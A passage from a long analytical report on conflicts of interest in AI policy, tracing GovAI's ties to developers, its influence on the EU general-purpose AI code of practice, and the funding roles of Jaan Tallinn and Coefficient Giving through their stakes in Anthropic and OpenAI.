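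Much of this advice is private. The annual reports do not name the companies that received feedback or describe the recommendations, so officials cannot compare what GovAI recommended to a company with what it later told officials the law should require. GovAI could fix this fairly easily by publishing its comments once a company has released its framework. Some of the discussion involves a wider group. In November 2024, GovAI and the AI Security Institute held a conference on safety frameworks for about 100 people from the companies, universities and civil society, with presentations on 51 papers.

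### Applying the three tests

GovAI has ties through which influence could pass. The strongest ended in 2024, when Dafoe stopped chairing its advisory board. The remaining ties are affiliates at Google DeepMind, alumni at several developers, funders whose donors may hold shares, and advisory work with companies.

There is much less evidence that these ties changed GovAI's positions. One test is whether GovAI publishes work unwelcome to developers, and in 2025 it did. One paper, co-written by Anderljung and Freund, examined company policies that let a developer weaken its safeguards when a competitor releases a comparable model without them. GovAI says the paper identified concerns with this approach. If every developer had such a clause, the least careful one could set the standard for the rest, but a company that gave up its clause would have to accept a commercial disadvantage.

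Garfinkel co-wrote another paper on how outside bodies could review whether companies keep to their own frameworks. Such reviews would end developers' current freedom to declare themselves compliant. Peter Wills, a GovAI researcher, argued for regulatory supervision, in which officials continuously monitor a firm, much as bank supervisors do. A report on British policy proposed a new regulator for advanced AI development. These positions are more definite than the cautious ones GovAI described in 2021, so if its ties to developers were making it more timid, the effect was too weak to show.

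This evidence is useful but limited. The proposals are moderate, and GovAI's own summary calls supervision only "a potentially good approach". A critical paper also doesn't show whether GovAI presses the same point in meetings with officials, which are not public. In 2024 GovAI researchers designed a rubric for grading companies' safety frameworks. Grades for named companies would demonstrate independence better, and would be the kind of ranking for which GovAI promised recusals in 2021.

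Work that burdens developers also does little to answer critics who think safety rules protect large companies from small ones, although these proposals apply only to companies at the frontier. These critics have a better example in a 2023 report, published while Dafoe still chaired the advisory board. It argued that for some highly capable models likely to appear in the near future, the risks of open-sourcing (releasing a model for anyone to download and modify) might outweigh the benefits. That conclusion suits developers that sell access to models they keep private. It also follows naturally from a concern about misuse, since nobody can recall a model once it is public, and GovAI's researchers had that concern for reasons unrelated to anyone's sales.

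Dafoe's departure from the board allows a rough comparison over time. In 2023, when a DeepMind manager chaired the board, GovAI researchers led a paper that considered licences for frontier models. In 2025, when no developer's employee was on the board, they were writing about supervision and outside reviews. Both sets of ideas involve substantial oversight, with no obvious shift towards more or less of it. But with a single organisation in a fast-changing field, only a very large effect would be visible.

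The ties may have done more to spread GovAI's opinions than to change them. GovAI's spending tripled between 2023 and 2025, and its staff doubled. Philanthropists funded that growth and companies invited GovAI's comments, presumably because both found its approach sensible. A group that wanted to halt frontier development would be unlikely to receive the same invitations, so officials may hear more from GovAI than from harsher critics. This meets the second test at most in part, but it may well be the most important effect of the ties.

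Private advice to a company is not a rule, and a company that improves its safety framework after talking to GovAI has probably done the public some good. The EU's code of practice, which a senior member of GovAI's staff had a formal role in drafting, is the best place to look for an outcome that meets the third test.

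## From a co-written paper to the EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI explains in detail how developers can comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Several of the code's duties resemble proposals in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a paper that GovAI researchers wrote with employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other organisations. Markus Anderljung, one of the paper's main authors, later helped draft the code.

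### Who wrote the paper

The paper has 24 authors. The table counts anyone with a post at a developer under that developer, and anyone else with a post at GovAI under GovAI.

| Employer | Authors |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4 (one also a University of Toronto professor) |
| Google DeepMind | 2 |
| Microsoft | 1 |
| Cohere For AI, the research arm of the developer Cohere | 1 |
| GovAI | 4 |
| Other think tanks and non-profits | 5 |
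| Universities | 5 (one worked on the paper while a contractor for OpenAI) |
| Akin Gump, a law firm | 2 |

A third of the authors therefore worked for a developer, and their role was larger than that share suggests. The paper credits Anderljung and two OpenAI employees, Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe, with the largest contributions, including the writing and research. Three more people, including Joslyn Barnhart of Google DeepMind, helped to set its direction. According to a note in the paper, the authors did not necessarily endorse every claim and were not speaking for their employers.

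Readers could at least see all this on the first page. Some opponents of early regulation have been less open. For example, the 2024 article *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* did not list the company ties of five of its 17 authors. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* names the companies as Meta, World Labs, Together.ai, Databricks, Anyscale and :probabl, and future AI rules could affect any of them. A note added to *A Path* in October 2024 acknowledged that several authors had "unlisted affiliations" but did not name them.

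The critics who found this support early regulation, so they had a motive to look. But they name the five, so anyone can check. The article's first author, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, was not one of the five, and he later helped draft the EU code with Anderljung.

### What the paper proposed

Anderljung and his co-authors argued that the most capable models create three problems for regulators. A model can develop dangerous abilities that nobody predicted, its developer cannot reliably stop people from misusing it, and its capabilities spread quickly once someone leaks, publishes or copies it. They wanted governments to start a process for writing safety standards that would include academics, ethicists and consumer representatives as well as companies. Developers would register with a regulator and report on the models they were building.

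They listed options for making developers comply, in order of increasing strictness: voluntary certification, a supervisory authority that could fine companies, and a government licence to release a frontier model or even to train one. They thought voluntary measures alone would probably fail. They were much more hesitant about licences, which they considered justified only for the riskiest activities and possibly excessive for the models of 2023.

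The paper describes one disagreement among its authors, over which models to cover. Its main definition includes any highly capable model that could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Some authors would have preferred to cover all development that goes beyond existing capabilities, for instance by using more computation than any model already in use. The main definition ties the rules to their purpose, but somebody has to judge how dangerous a model might be before knowing whether the rules apply. The alternative is easier to apply but would cover some harmless advances.

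The paper also left open how soon dangerous capabilities would arrive and whether training would remain expensive. If millions of people could build models with such capabilities, a system designed to supervise a handful of companies would not work.

They listed regulatory capture as a risk of their own proposals, because regulators might depend on companies for expertise. Their suggested precautions included consulting many interest groups and requiring a cooling-off period before regulators could work for companies they had regulated.

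### Compute thresholds and small firms

A compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, so a regulator doesn't have to judge the model's danger in advance. In an appendix, Anderljung and colleagues discussed a threshold of 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. A regulator can work out the number from a developer's plans before training starts, and a developer that can pay for that much computation can probably pay for compliance too. But algorithms improve, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that the threshold could fall over time to allow for this. They made no firm recommendation, though they thought it might be sensible to start by exempting every model below 10^26.

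The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) describes the EU's version. The AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its number of users and the tools it can operate. The developer of a designated or presumed model must test it, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from cyberattack and report serious incidents.

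There is little evidence that GovAI influenced the EU's threshold. The paper discussed a figure ten times higher, focused mainly on the United States, and avoided the phrase "general-purpose AI" to prevent confusion with the EU's terms. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, used the same figure as the paper, 10^26, but that doesn't show where the officials got it. GovAI staff gave opinions on the Act's scope through the Commission's Joint Research Centre in 2025, after the threshold had become law. The paper may have helped to make compute a respectable basis for regulation, but attributing the EU's threshold to GovAI would require evidence from the people who negotiated the Act.

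Critics who think safety rules protect large companies object most strongly to licensing, because a licence is a fixed cost that burdens new firms most. Anderljung and colleagues accepted part of this objection, warning that licensing could concentrate power in the companies that held licences. They suggested subsidies for smaller developers and action against abuses of market dominance.

They also replied that the threshold would exempt most start-ups, since they estimated that a training run of 10^26 operations would cost nearly $100 million or more in computation alone. This is a good answer for firms that train small models or build products on somebody else's. It is weaker for the EU's threshold, which at the same prices corresponds to about $10 million. If the threshold fell over time, as they suggested, it would cover still smaller firms. The exemption also doesn't help a new company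 that has just raised enough money to compete at the frontier, which is the kind of company incumbents have most reason to fear.

The EU did not adopt licensing, however. A developer above the threshold has duties to meet but needs no licence to train or release a model.

### Safety frameworks and GovAI's vice-chair

The 2023 paper also described something close to what developers now call a safety framework, in which a developer would decide in advance how the results of its risk assessment would affect a model's release. If the assessment found no severe risk, the developer could release the model without further restrictions. If it was inconclusive, the developer would release the model cautiously and monitor it for perhaps a year. A dangerous model with some safe uses would need safeguards such as identity checks on customers. If nobody could reduce the risks enough, the developer would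 not release the model and would consider deleting it.

Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and other leading developers followed with their own. The EU code then made such frameworks part of legal compliance. A company that signs the code and has a model with systemic risk must write a framework, follow it and share it with the AI Office. It must also send the office a report on each such model before putting it on the market. A company that does not sign must still meet the Act's duties and show in some other way that it does.

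Unlike the threshold, this duty has a documented link to GovAI. In the summer of 2024 the AI Office invited independent experts to apply to lead four working groups and appointed 13 as chairs and vice-chairs. Their main task was to turn comments from hundreds of participants into successive drafts. The European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports nearly 1,000 people at the opening online meeting and almost 430 written submissions. The experts produced three drafts and delivered the final version on 10 July 2025, about two months late.

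Anderljung was one of two vice-chairs of the fourth group, which dealt with how companies manage risk internally. Its chair was Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament and a prominent critic of large technology companies. GovAI was advising developers on the same subject at the time, and Anderljung's views on it were public. For example, *From Principles to Rules* (2024), which he co-wrote, lists risk assessments and security measures among the duties governments could impose on frontier developers.

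A GovAI director had a formal role in writing the part of the code closest to GovAI's research, which is much stronger evidence of influence than a resemblance between two texts. It is harder to say how much difference he made, because the published drafts name all 13 experts but do not show who wrote which sentence. The leading companies also all had frameworks of some kind by then, and the experts might well have required frameworks without him.

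### The rules for chairs

The AI Office required candidates for chair and vice-chair to have "no financial interest or other interest" that might affect their independence. They had to declare any direct or indirect interests and undertake to act in the public interest. The office said it might publish the declarations. Its call for applicants did not mention recusal from particular topics or any limit on the jobs chairs could take afterwards.

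The chairs were unpaid, so in practice somebody else had to support them through months of work. GovAI, which relies on philanthropic foundations, presumably supported Anderljung. An unpaid role keeps out people who want the money but favours candidates whose employers can spare them. Those employers' funders in effect subsidise the drafting.

The only mention of GovAI in the Commission's short biography of Anderljung was his earlier post as deputy director. GovAI's *Markus Anderljung* page shows that he was its director of policy and research while he was a vice-chair. This looks more like careless editing than concealment, but a participant who relied on the biography would have thought he had left GovAI.

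Nitarshan Rajkumar, a vice-chair of the group on technical safeguards, was working on international policy at Anthropic by November 2025, four months after the code appeared. GovAI lists him as a speaker at one of its events that month but does not say when he was hired. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected his drafting. But a cooling-off period, which the 2023 paper had recommended for regulators, would have prevented the question from arising.

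### What the model providers got

In each round of drafting, the AI Office invited the developers to separate workshops, on the grounds that they would have to follow the code. This gave them access to the chairs that other participants lacked. The Office promised to make these discussions transparent, for example by giving minutes to all participants.

In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, published an investigation based on interviews with insiders and confidential lobbying papers. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, participants never received the minutes. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of the firms reportedly invited to the workshops. About 350 other organisations had only large online meetings, where they could not unmute themselves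 or post comments. They submitted questions in advance through an app, other participants voted on them, and the organisers normally considered the top ten. Civil society groups got their own workshop after the third draft. A participant from Article 19, a free-expression campaign group, recalled the organisers saying then that only minor changes were still possible.

The Commission denied complaints that companies had better access, while Google complained that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. These complaints could both be accurate, since a company could be in a small minority at the general meetings and still have the chairs' full attention at a workshop. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some civil society groups praised the openness of the process but found it too fast and too technical to follow easily. Tech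 Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* adds that leading American companies had one-to-one meetings and exclusive access to the latest text near the end of the process.

The two campaign groups then complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) describes the complaint, which was about two consultancies that the Commission had hired to support the drafting, not about the chairs or GovAI. Wavestone had a contract with Microsoft to help French companies adopt its AI assistant, and won a Microsoft award in 2024. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which earns substantial revenue from generative AI services. The groups argued that these interests should have disqualified both firms under EU procurement rules.

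The consultancies' partner in the contract was the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank. Its corporate members included Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and members pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year, partly for a say in its research priorities. This is a more direct financial tie to developers than any that GovAI is known to have. According to insiders, the contractors organised meetings and summarised written comments for the drafters. Summarising hundreds of comments gives some influence over which ones the drafters notice, even if the work sounds clerical. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could still be a political problem.

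### How three duties changed

The campaigners' strongest evidence is that the code changed markedly between the second draft in December 2024 and the third in March 2025. The final version kept some of those changes and reversed others.

| Duty | Second draft | Third draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination | Required | Optional, "for potential consideration" | Not among the four risks that signatories must always assess |
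| Check datasets obtained from others for copyright problems | Copyright "due diligence" | "Reasonable efforts" to obtain information | No separate duty |
| Prevent copyright infringement by the model | Prohibit infringing uses | "Reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output | Use technical safeguards and prohibit infringing uses in the terms of service |

Google and Microsoft had each asked, in identical wording, for discrimination to become an optional risk, and the third draft made it one. A specific private request followed by a matching change is good evidence of influence, though the chairs may have found the companies' legal argument convincing. The Act defines systemic risks partly as risks specific to the most capable models, and even quite weak models can discriminate. Opponents of the change could reply that the definition also covers foreseeable harm to fundamental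 rights.

Members of the European Parliament made a similar protest in March 2025. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) quotes their complaint that the drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" a law that the EU's legislators had already agreed. Fortune (2025) reported that lawmakers who had helped shape the Act also feared the Commission was responding to pressure from the Trump administration.

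The four compulsory risks in the final code are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. They closely match the examples of dangerous capabilities in the 2023 paper. The list leaves out discrimination, and critics who think that safety groups distract governments from present-day harms could reasonably point to that. But the Act's preamble mentions similar dangers alongside discrimination, and the leaked papers show that Google and Microsoft asked for the change. The second working group handled the list of risks and the first handled copyright, while Anderljung was in the fourth.

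The requirement for outside testing fared better than the copyright rules. The final code requires companies to have independent evaluators test models with systemic risk, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has looked for a qualified evaluator and not found one. A non-profit worker told the campaigners that companies had resisted external evaluation, but far less than they resisted the copyright rules. The 2023 paper had also called for outside scrutiny, so developers won exceptions to a duty that safety researchers cared about but did not get it removed.

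### Who signed, and whether this was capture

Companies had leverage because signing was voluntary. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that without the developers' signatures the code would be "a joke", so the drafters had to concede enough to get them.

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and objected that the rest of the code would harm innovation and went too far on copyright. Meta refused to sign. It said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act, which was also its complaint about the second draft.

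xAI's choice suggests that a frontier developer could accept the safety duties more easily than the copyright ones. This fits the suspicion that safety rules mostly write into law what leading companies already do. But signatories also have to show their frameworks to a regulator and admit outside evaluators, and no company had to do either under its own voluntary policy.

The code is nevertheless a poor example of capture through a think tank. OpenAI employees helped to write the paper, and one of their co-authors helped to write the code, but there is no evidence that these ties changed what GovAI's researchers proposed. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) describes technology companies using their access to officials that year to fight binding requirements for the models underlying products like ChatGPT. But in the same year, some of their employees put their names to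 a paper which concluded that self-regulation would not be enough. Companies sometimes oppose a law while trying to influence its details, but in the known examples here they went directly to officials rather than through a think tank.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their turnover or €15 million for breaching their duties under the Act, as Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Uuk also names Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of GovAI's four directors, as chair of the scientific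 panel that advises on enforcing the Act. GovAI therefore has a continuing link to the regulator as well as to the companies.

Someone who cares most about discrimination or authors' rights has good reason to say that private interests weakened the code. The case against GovAI would need evidence from Anderljung's working group, such as a safety duty that became weaker after a developer objected. The minutes of the provider workshops would be the obvious place to look for it.

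## The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Jaan Tallinn

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge studies threats to human survival. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Estonian programmer Jaan Tallinn founded it in 2012. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has since become one of the main donors to AI safety work. He also owns a stake in Anthropic reportedly worth about $18 billion (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Investor Jaan Tallinn Warns AI Could Cause Human Extinction Within Years*). His grants fund many of the groups that advise governments on AI, including GovAI.

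### The Cambridge centre

CSER works on several catastrophic risks, including AI, engineered diseases and extreme climate change. In its appeal to donors, *Support us*, CSER describes a community of academics, policymakers and "technologists from AI giants", and offers to spend donations on reports for policymakers and industry. Contact with companies is therefore part of its work. As its example of policy impact, CSER cites its influence on the Pope's encyclical on climate change.

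The centre's best-known AI policy work is a 2018 report on how criminals and governments might misuse AI, which its researchers wrote with people from Oxford, OpenAI and elsewhere. The 26 people who wrote it included Allan Dafoe, Ben Garfinkel and Helen Toner, who have all since helped to run GovAI, and Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who were then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. The report came out three years before Tallinn invested in Anthropic, so his shares can't explain its recommendations. But it shows how few people worked on AI policy at the time, and how well the future developers and their future advisers knew each other.

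CSER says its work would be impossible without donors. Tallinn's money has also supported a related Cambridge group, the AI: Futures and Responsibility Programme, which received $280,000 in 2024. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's first executive director, runs that programme. He is also the GovAI director who chairs the EU's scientific panel on AI.

The chair of the European Commission's scientific panel runs a programme that has taken money from a large Anthropic shareholder, while the Commission is questioning Anthropic. This deserves more attention than it has had. The grant was modest and went to the university, and nothing suggests that it affected his advice. It is still a conflict of interest in the sense used here, because it could bias his judgement, whether or not it does.

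Jess Whittlestone researched AI policy at Cambridge before moving to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, to lead its AI work. Tallinn also funds the think tank, so a researcher can change employers within this field and still depend partly on the same donor.

### Tallinn's stakes in AI companies

Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind, before Google bought it, and an early backer of OpenAI. Kahn (2020) reports in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* that in 2018 and 2020 Tallinn gave cryptocurrency then worth about $750,000 to Faculty AI, a London company that builds AI systems for businesses and governments. His investment firm owned just under 9 per cent of Faculty, which had recently won seven British government contracts. The gift paid for research on making AI fair and explainable. Tallinn said this research might also make more powerful systems safer, which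 may well be right, but the gift also helped a company in which he held a stake.

His investment in Anthropic is far larger. Dario Amodei approached him in early 2021 while looking for backers, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026). Tallinn then led the company's first large funding round, which raised $124 million.

Estimates of the current size of his stake come from journalists. In November 2026, as Anthropic listed on the stock market, Деловые ведомости's *Состояние Яана Таллинна превысило 15 млрд евро благодаря IPO Anthropic* (2026) put his total assets at €15.5 billion, or somewhat under $18 billion. That is about the same as Faisal's later figure for the Anthropic shares alone, so at least one of the estimates is rough. Both attribute most of his current wealth to Anthropic. Two months earlier, Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinnal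 on potentsiaal jõuda maailma 100 rikkaima sekka. 2027. aastal* reported the same conclusion from the compilers of Estonia's main rich list.

Tallinn's formal power over Anthropic looks slight. *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) valued the company at $1.1 trillion the day after it listed, and a stake of $18 billion is less than 2 per cent of that. Anthropic's seven co-founders control 50.1 per cent of the shareholder votes. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* (2026), in the newsletter *Inside the Black Box*, describes Tallinn as an observer on Anthropic's board, which would let him attend meetings but not vote. The article appeared before the listing, and companies often end such arrangements when they go public.

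The worry about Tallinn is mainly that a great deal of his money depends on rules his grantees help to write, not that he might control Anthropic.

### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund chooses grants

Tallinn gives much of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which uses outside recommenders to decide who should get it. Supporters see this as a way to keep his investments separate from his grants.

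Each recommender reads the applications and estimates how much good each successive slice of money would do at each organisation. The estimates usually fall as an organisation's needs are met. For example, a recommender might think that the first $100,000 for a new charity would do more good than the tenth $100,000 for an established one. Software combines the estimates into a suggested grant for each applicant. Applicants do not need majority approval, so a few enthusiastic recommenders can get money for a group that the others would ignore.

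In 2024 the fund divided its recommenders into a main group and two smaller ones, one focused on freedom and the other on fairness. That round distributed about $21 million to 89 recipients. The table lists some of the recipients that work on AI policy or assess AI companies.

| Recipient | Grant in the 2024 round | Largest part recommended by |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group | $1,146,000 | Main group |
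| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $1,083,000 | Main group |
| Longview Philanthropy, which also funds GovAI | $522,000 | Main group |
| Foundation for American Innovation | $518,000 | Main group |
| Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group | $288,000 | Main group |
| AI: Futures and Responsibility Programme, Cambridge | $280,000 | Fairness group |
| METR, which tests developers' models | $204,000 | Main group |
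| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | $183,000 | Freedom group |
| AI Policy Institute | $142,000 | Freedom group |
| SaferAI, which rates developers | $95,000 | An average of the recommenders |
| The Midas Project, a critic of AI companies | $31,000 | Main group |

In the same round, a separate entity, not Tallinn himself, gave the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm another $1.6 million. GovAI received nothing in this round but named the fund among its supporters for 2025. Longview also supports GovAI, so some of Tallinn's money may reach it through both the fund and Longview.

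Other advisers award some of the money before the full review, as quick "speculation" grants. These totalled about $5.7 million in 2024. One recipient, the Atlas Computing Institute, had already received $795,000 when the recommenders concluded that $184,000 would have been enough. This is a weakness in the fund's controls, though it has no obvious connection with Anthropic.

### How much separation the recommenders give

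The 2024 results suggest that the recommenders exercise their own judgement. The main group recommended nothing for Ó hÉigeartaigh's programme, even though Tallinn co-founded the centre where Ó hÉigeartaigh became known. The programme got its grant because the fairness group valued it. If Tallinn were quietly choosing the recipients, the groups would probably agree more often.

The recipients also include organisations that an AI investor would be unlikely to fund to protect his shares. The Midas Project campaigns against developers that break their safety promises, and the Center for AI Policy wanted the US government to license the most powerful models. Both received smaller grants than the better-known think tanks, but they also had smaller budgets.

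However, the system has limits that better recommenders could not fix. Tallinn has said that about half of his giving does not appear on the fund's list, so its procedures may not cover that half. The fund also only makes recommendations, so he can presumably refuse to pay. He would rarely need to, because recommenders know whose money they are allocating and tend to come from the same circles as the applicants. Outside recommenders therefore protect much better against a donor's instructions than against cultural capture.

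*EA as a Moloch Nobody Chose* (2026), a forum essay about Anthropic's employees as donors, describes how this could happen without any pressure. It argues that donors who share friends, information and a financial interest will tend to like the same organisations, and "nobody needs to make a phone call". The essay acknowledges that employees of drug companies give to critics of the industry all the time. Its argument requires only that enough donors lean the same way, but it has no data showing that they do.

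The recommenders also have no influence over the size of the budget, and this is where Tallinn's shares matter most. He has described his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety, and has said that his giving rises and falls with his wealth. The fund's listed grants grew from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, when he could not easily sell his Anthropic shares. A stock market listing should eventually make them easier to sell. One per cent of $18 billion is $180 million, more than the $150 million that *Who Funds the Watchdogs* gives as the fund's total since 2019.

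A think tank that relies on the fund therefore has reason to hope that Anthropic's share price stays high. Its staff may never think about this, and any one report would hardly affect the price. But a rule that halved Anthropic's value could also reduce the field's future income, regardless of who the fund's recommenders are.

### SaferAI's ratings of Anthropic

SaferAI, a French non-profit, scores 12 AI companies on how well they manage risk, using 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* calls Tallinn SaferAI's primary funder, so the scores offer a small test of whether his grantees are lenient towards companies he has invested in.

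Anthropic has consistently ranked first, but its score has fallen from 2.2 out of 5 to 1.9, and then to the equivalent of about 1.7. The newsletter mentions three downgrades, but the three scores it includes show only two. The word "equivalent" suggests that SaferAI changed its scale, so part of the last drop may reflect a new method rather than a harsher opinion.

A rater that wanted to please an Anthropic investor would have little reason to lower the company's score once, let alone twice. Even the leading score is poor. But first place may matter more to Anthropic than a few tenths of a point, because customers and officials compare it with OpenAI and Google. One test for bias is whether a rater without Tallinn's money would rank the companies in the same order. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, also put Anthropic first in its 2025 ratings, but Tallinn co-founded that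 institute, so its agreement is weaker evidence against bias than it seems.

SaferAI may have a more awkward tie than the money. According to the newsletter, an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board and comments on technical projects, including the rating method, and SaferAI publishes no conflict-of-interest policy. Expert advice from a developer could easily improve the criteria, but it could also tilt them towards things Anthropic already does, such as publishing long documents about its procedures. SaferAI could address much of this suspicion by publishing the adviser's comments and saying which it adopted.

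### An investor who wants training to stop

Tallinn's public positions are the best evidence that his donations are not meant to protect his shares. He signed the 2023 open letter asking developers to pause training their most powerful systems for six months, and he has supported a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In December 2026, about two weeks after Anthropic's listing, he told the BBC that he expected human extinction within a few years if governments did not act. International Business Times' *Control AI Or Risk 'Extinction In The Next Few Years'* (2026) reports that he called for a moratorium on developing frontier models. He also welcomed the US government's decision to block the release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models, according to The Brussels Times' *Skype co-founder fears human exctinction due to AI* (2026).

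This is hard to see as salesmanship. Anthropic's share price depends heavily on the belief that its future models will earn much more than its present ones, and a lasting moratorium would damage that belief.

Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026) explains that under his proposal companies would stop training new models but people could go on using existing ones. Because Anthropic has some of the strongest models on the market, a freeze would spare it the cost of training their successors and prevent weaker competitors from catching up, which is close to the kind of rule that Stigler warned about. Anthropic's shareholders would probably still lose overall, since they have paid for growth. But a short or badly enforced pause could help the company more than it hurt, so Tallinn's support for one does not quite prove that he is acting against his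 own interests. Supporting a pause also carries little risk for him while no government is close to adopting the idea.

Tallinn has explained why he invested in Anthropic despite his worries about AI. He argues that its founders could easily have raised money elsewhere, so refusing would not have stopped the company. He also says that his returns pay for safety work, which the world needs more of if AI advances quickly. He accepts that his early support may have helped Anthropic recruit.

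This is a reasonable defence, but it does not address the investment's effect on Tallinn's judgement. The computer scientist Wei Dai turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic because he did not want to signal approval of its plans and thought that owning shares might bias him in its favour. Tallinn has said that the point about signalling approval gave him pause too.

The objection to an investor being a main funder of policy advice applies whatever his motives. An official who hears similar recommendations from GovAI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Center for AI Safety may count them as three independent opinions, without knowing that all three have received money from the same Anthropic shareholder. Bertrand and colleagues feared regulators were making this mistake with corporate grants. The three groups may be right, and they may have agreed before Tallinn gave them anything,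 but the official would still overestimate how many independent sources support the idea.

There is no known case of one of Tallinn's grantees softening a position for Anthropic's sake, or of a government adopting a rule that served the company at the public's expense because a grantee asked for it. Without his money, fewer organisations would be calling for limits on AI, and the companies' lobbyists would face less opposition. His critics would have a stronger case if they could show that groups he funds had avoided a policy that hurt Anthropic more than its competitors, while similar groups without his money had not.

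## Coefficient Giving, Good Ventures and the Anthropic shares

The largest donors to AI safety work are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Like Tallinn, they invested early in Anthropic and fund many of the groups that advise governments on AI. They choose most of their grants with the help of Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and has been GovAI's largest funder.

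### The foundation and its adviser

The couple's foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Coefficient's staff look for grantees and recommend how much to give them, and Good Ventures supplies most of the money. Coefficient grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell and became independent in 2017, according to Coacci's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025). Tax records compiled by Siviq list Tuna as president of Good Ventures and of two Coefficient organisations in 2024.

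Coefficient has given away $7 billion, most of it from the couple's fortune, and expects to give about $2 billion this year (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, an interview with its chief executive, Alexander Berger). Much of the money goes to causes unrelated to AI, such as malaria nets and vaccines. But the latest Good Ventures grants listed by Kindora, a database for fundraisers, include $2.5 million to GovAI, two grants totalling $4.5 million to RAND and $1.7 million to an AI governance programme at Oxford.

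Nobody has published a reliable figure for the share of AI safety policy work that the couple fund. Coefficient has said that it holds "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety, and has asked other donors to correct its blind spots. Single grants can be very large for such a small field. In November 2025, Coefficient gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a safety group that OpenAI brought in this summer to analyse a hacking incident involving AI agents. Berger told Smith that organisations like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support", and that regulators might later hire their staff.

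Opponents of AI regulation often cite much larger numbers. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a New York Post article about a report from the Bull Moose Project, an American conservative group. The report describes a network of donors around Coefficient that has spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion. Pixel Envy calls this deceptive, with some reason. The report's own figure for candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations is $611 million, about a tenth of the spending total. The $37.8 billion matches an estimate in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* of what Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to charity. If the figure comes from those pledges, the money is not Coefficient's and may not go to AI safety.

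### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy's first large tie to a developer was with OpenAI. In 2017 it recommended a grant of $30 million over three years, and its chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. This was a big commitment for the couple at the time, as Good Ventures spent $77 million on all its charitable work in the year to June 2017, according to tax filings in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*.

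OpenAI was then purely a non-profit, so the grant bought no shares. Open Philanthropy wrote at the time that the case for the grant depended on the partnership, and especially on the chance to influence OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. It hoped to use its money to influence a developer, which is the reverse of what critics of capture describe.

Open Philanthropy also disclosed personal ties. Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario was a researcher at OpenAI. Karnofsky shared a house with Dario Amodei and another OpenAI researcher, Paul Christiano, both of whom were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. OpenAI later made both Amodeis vice-presidents.

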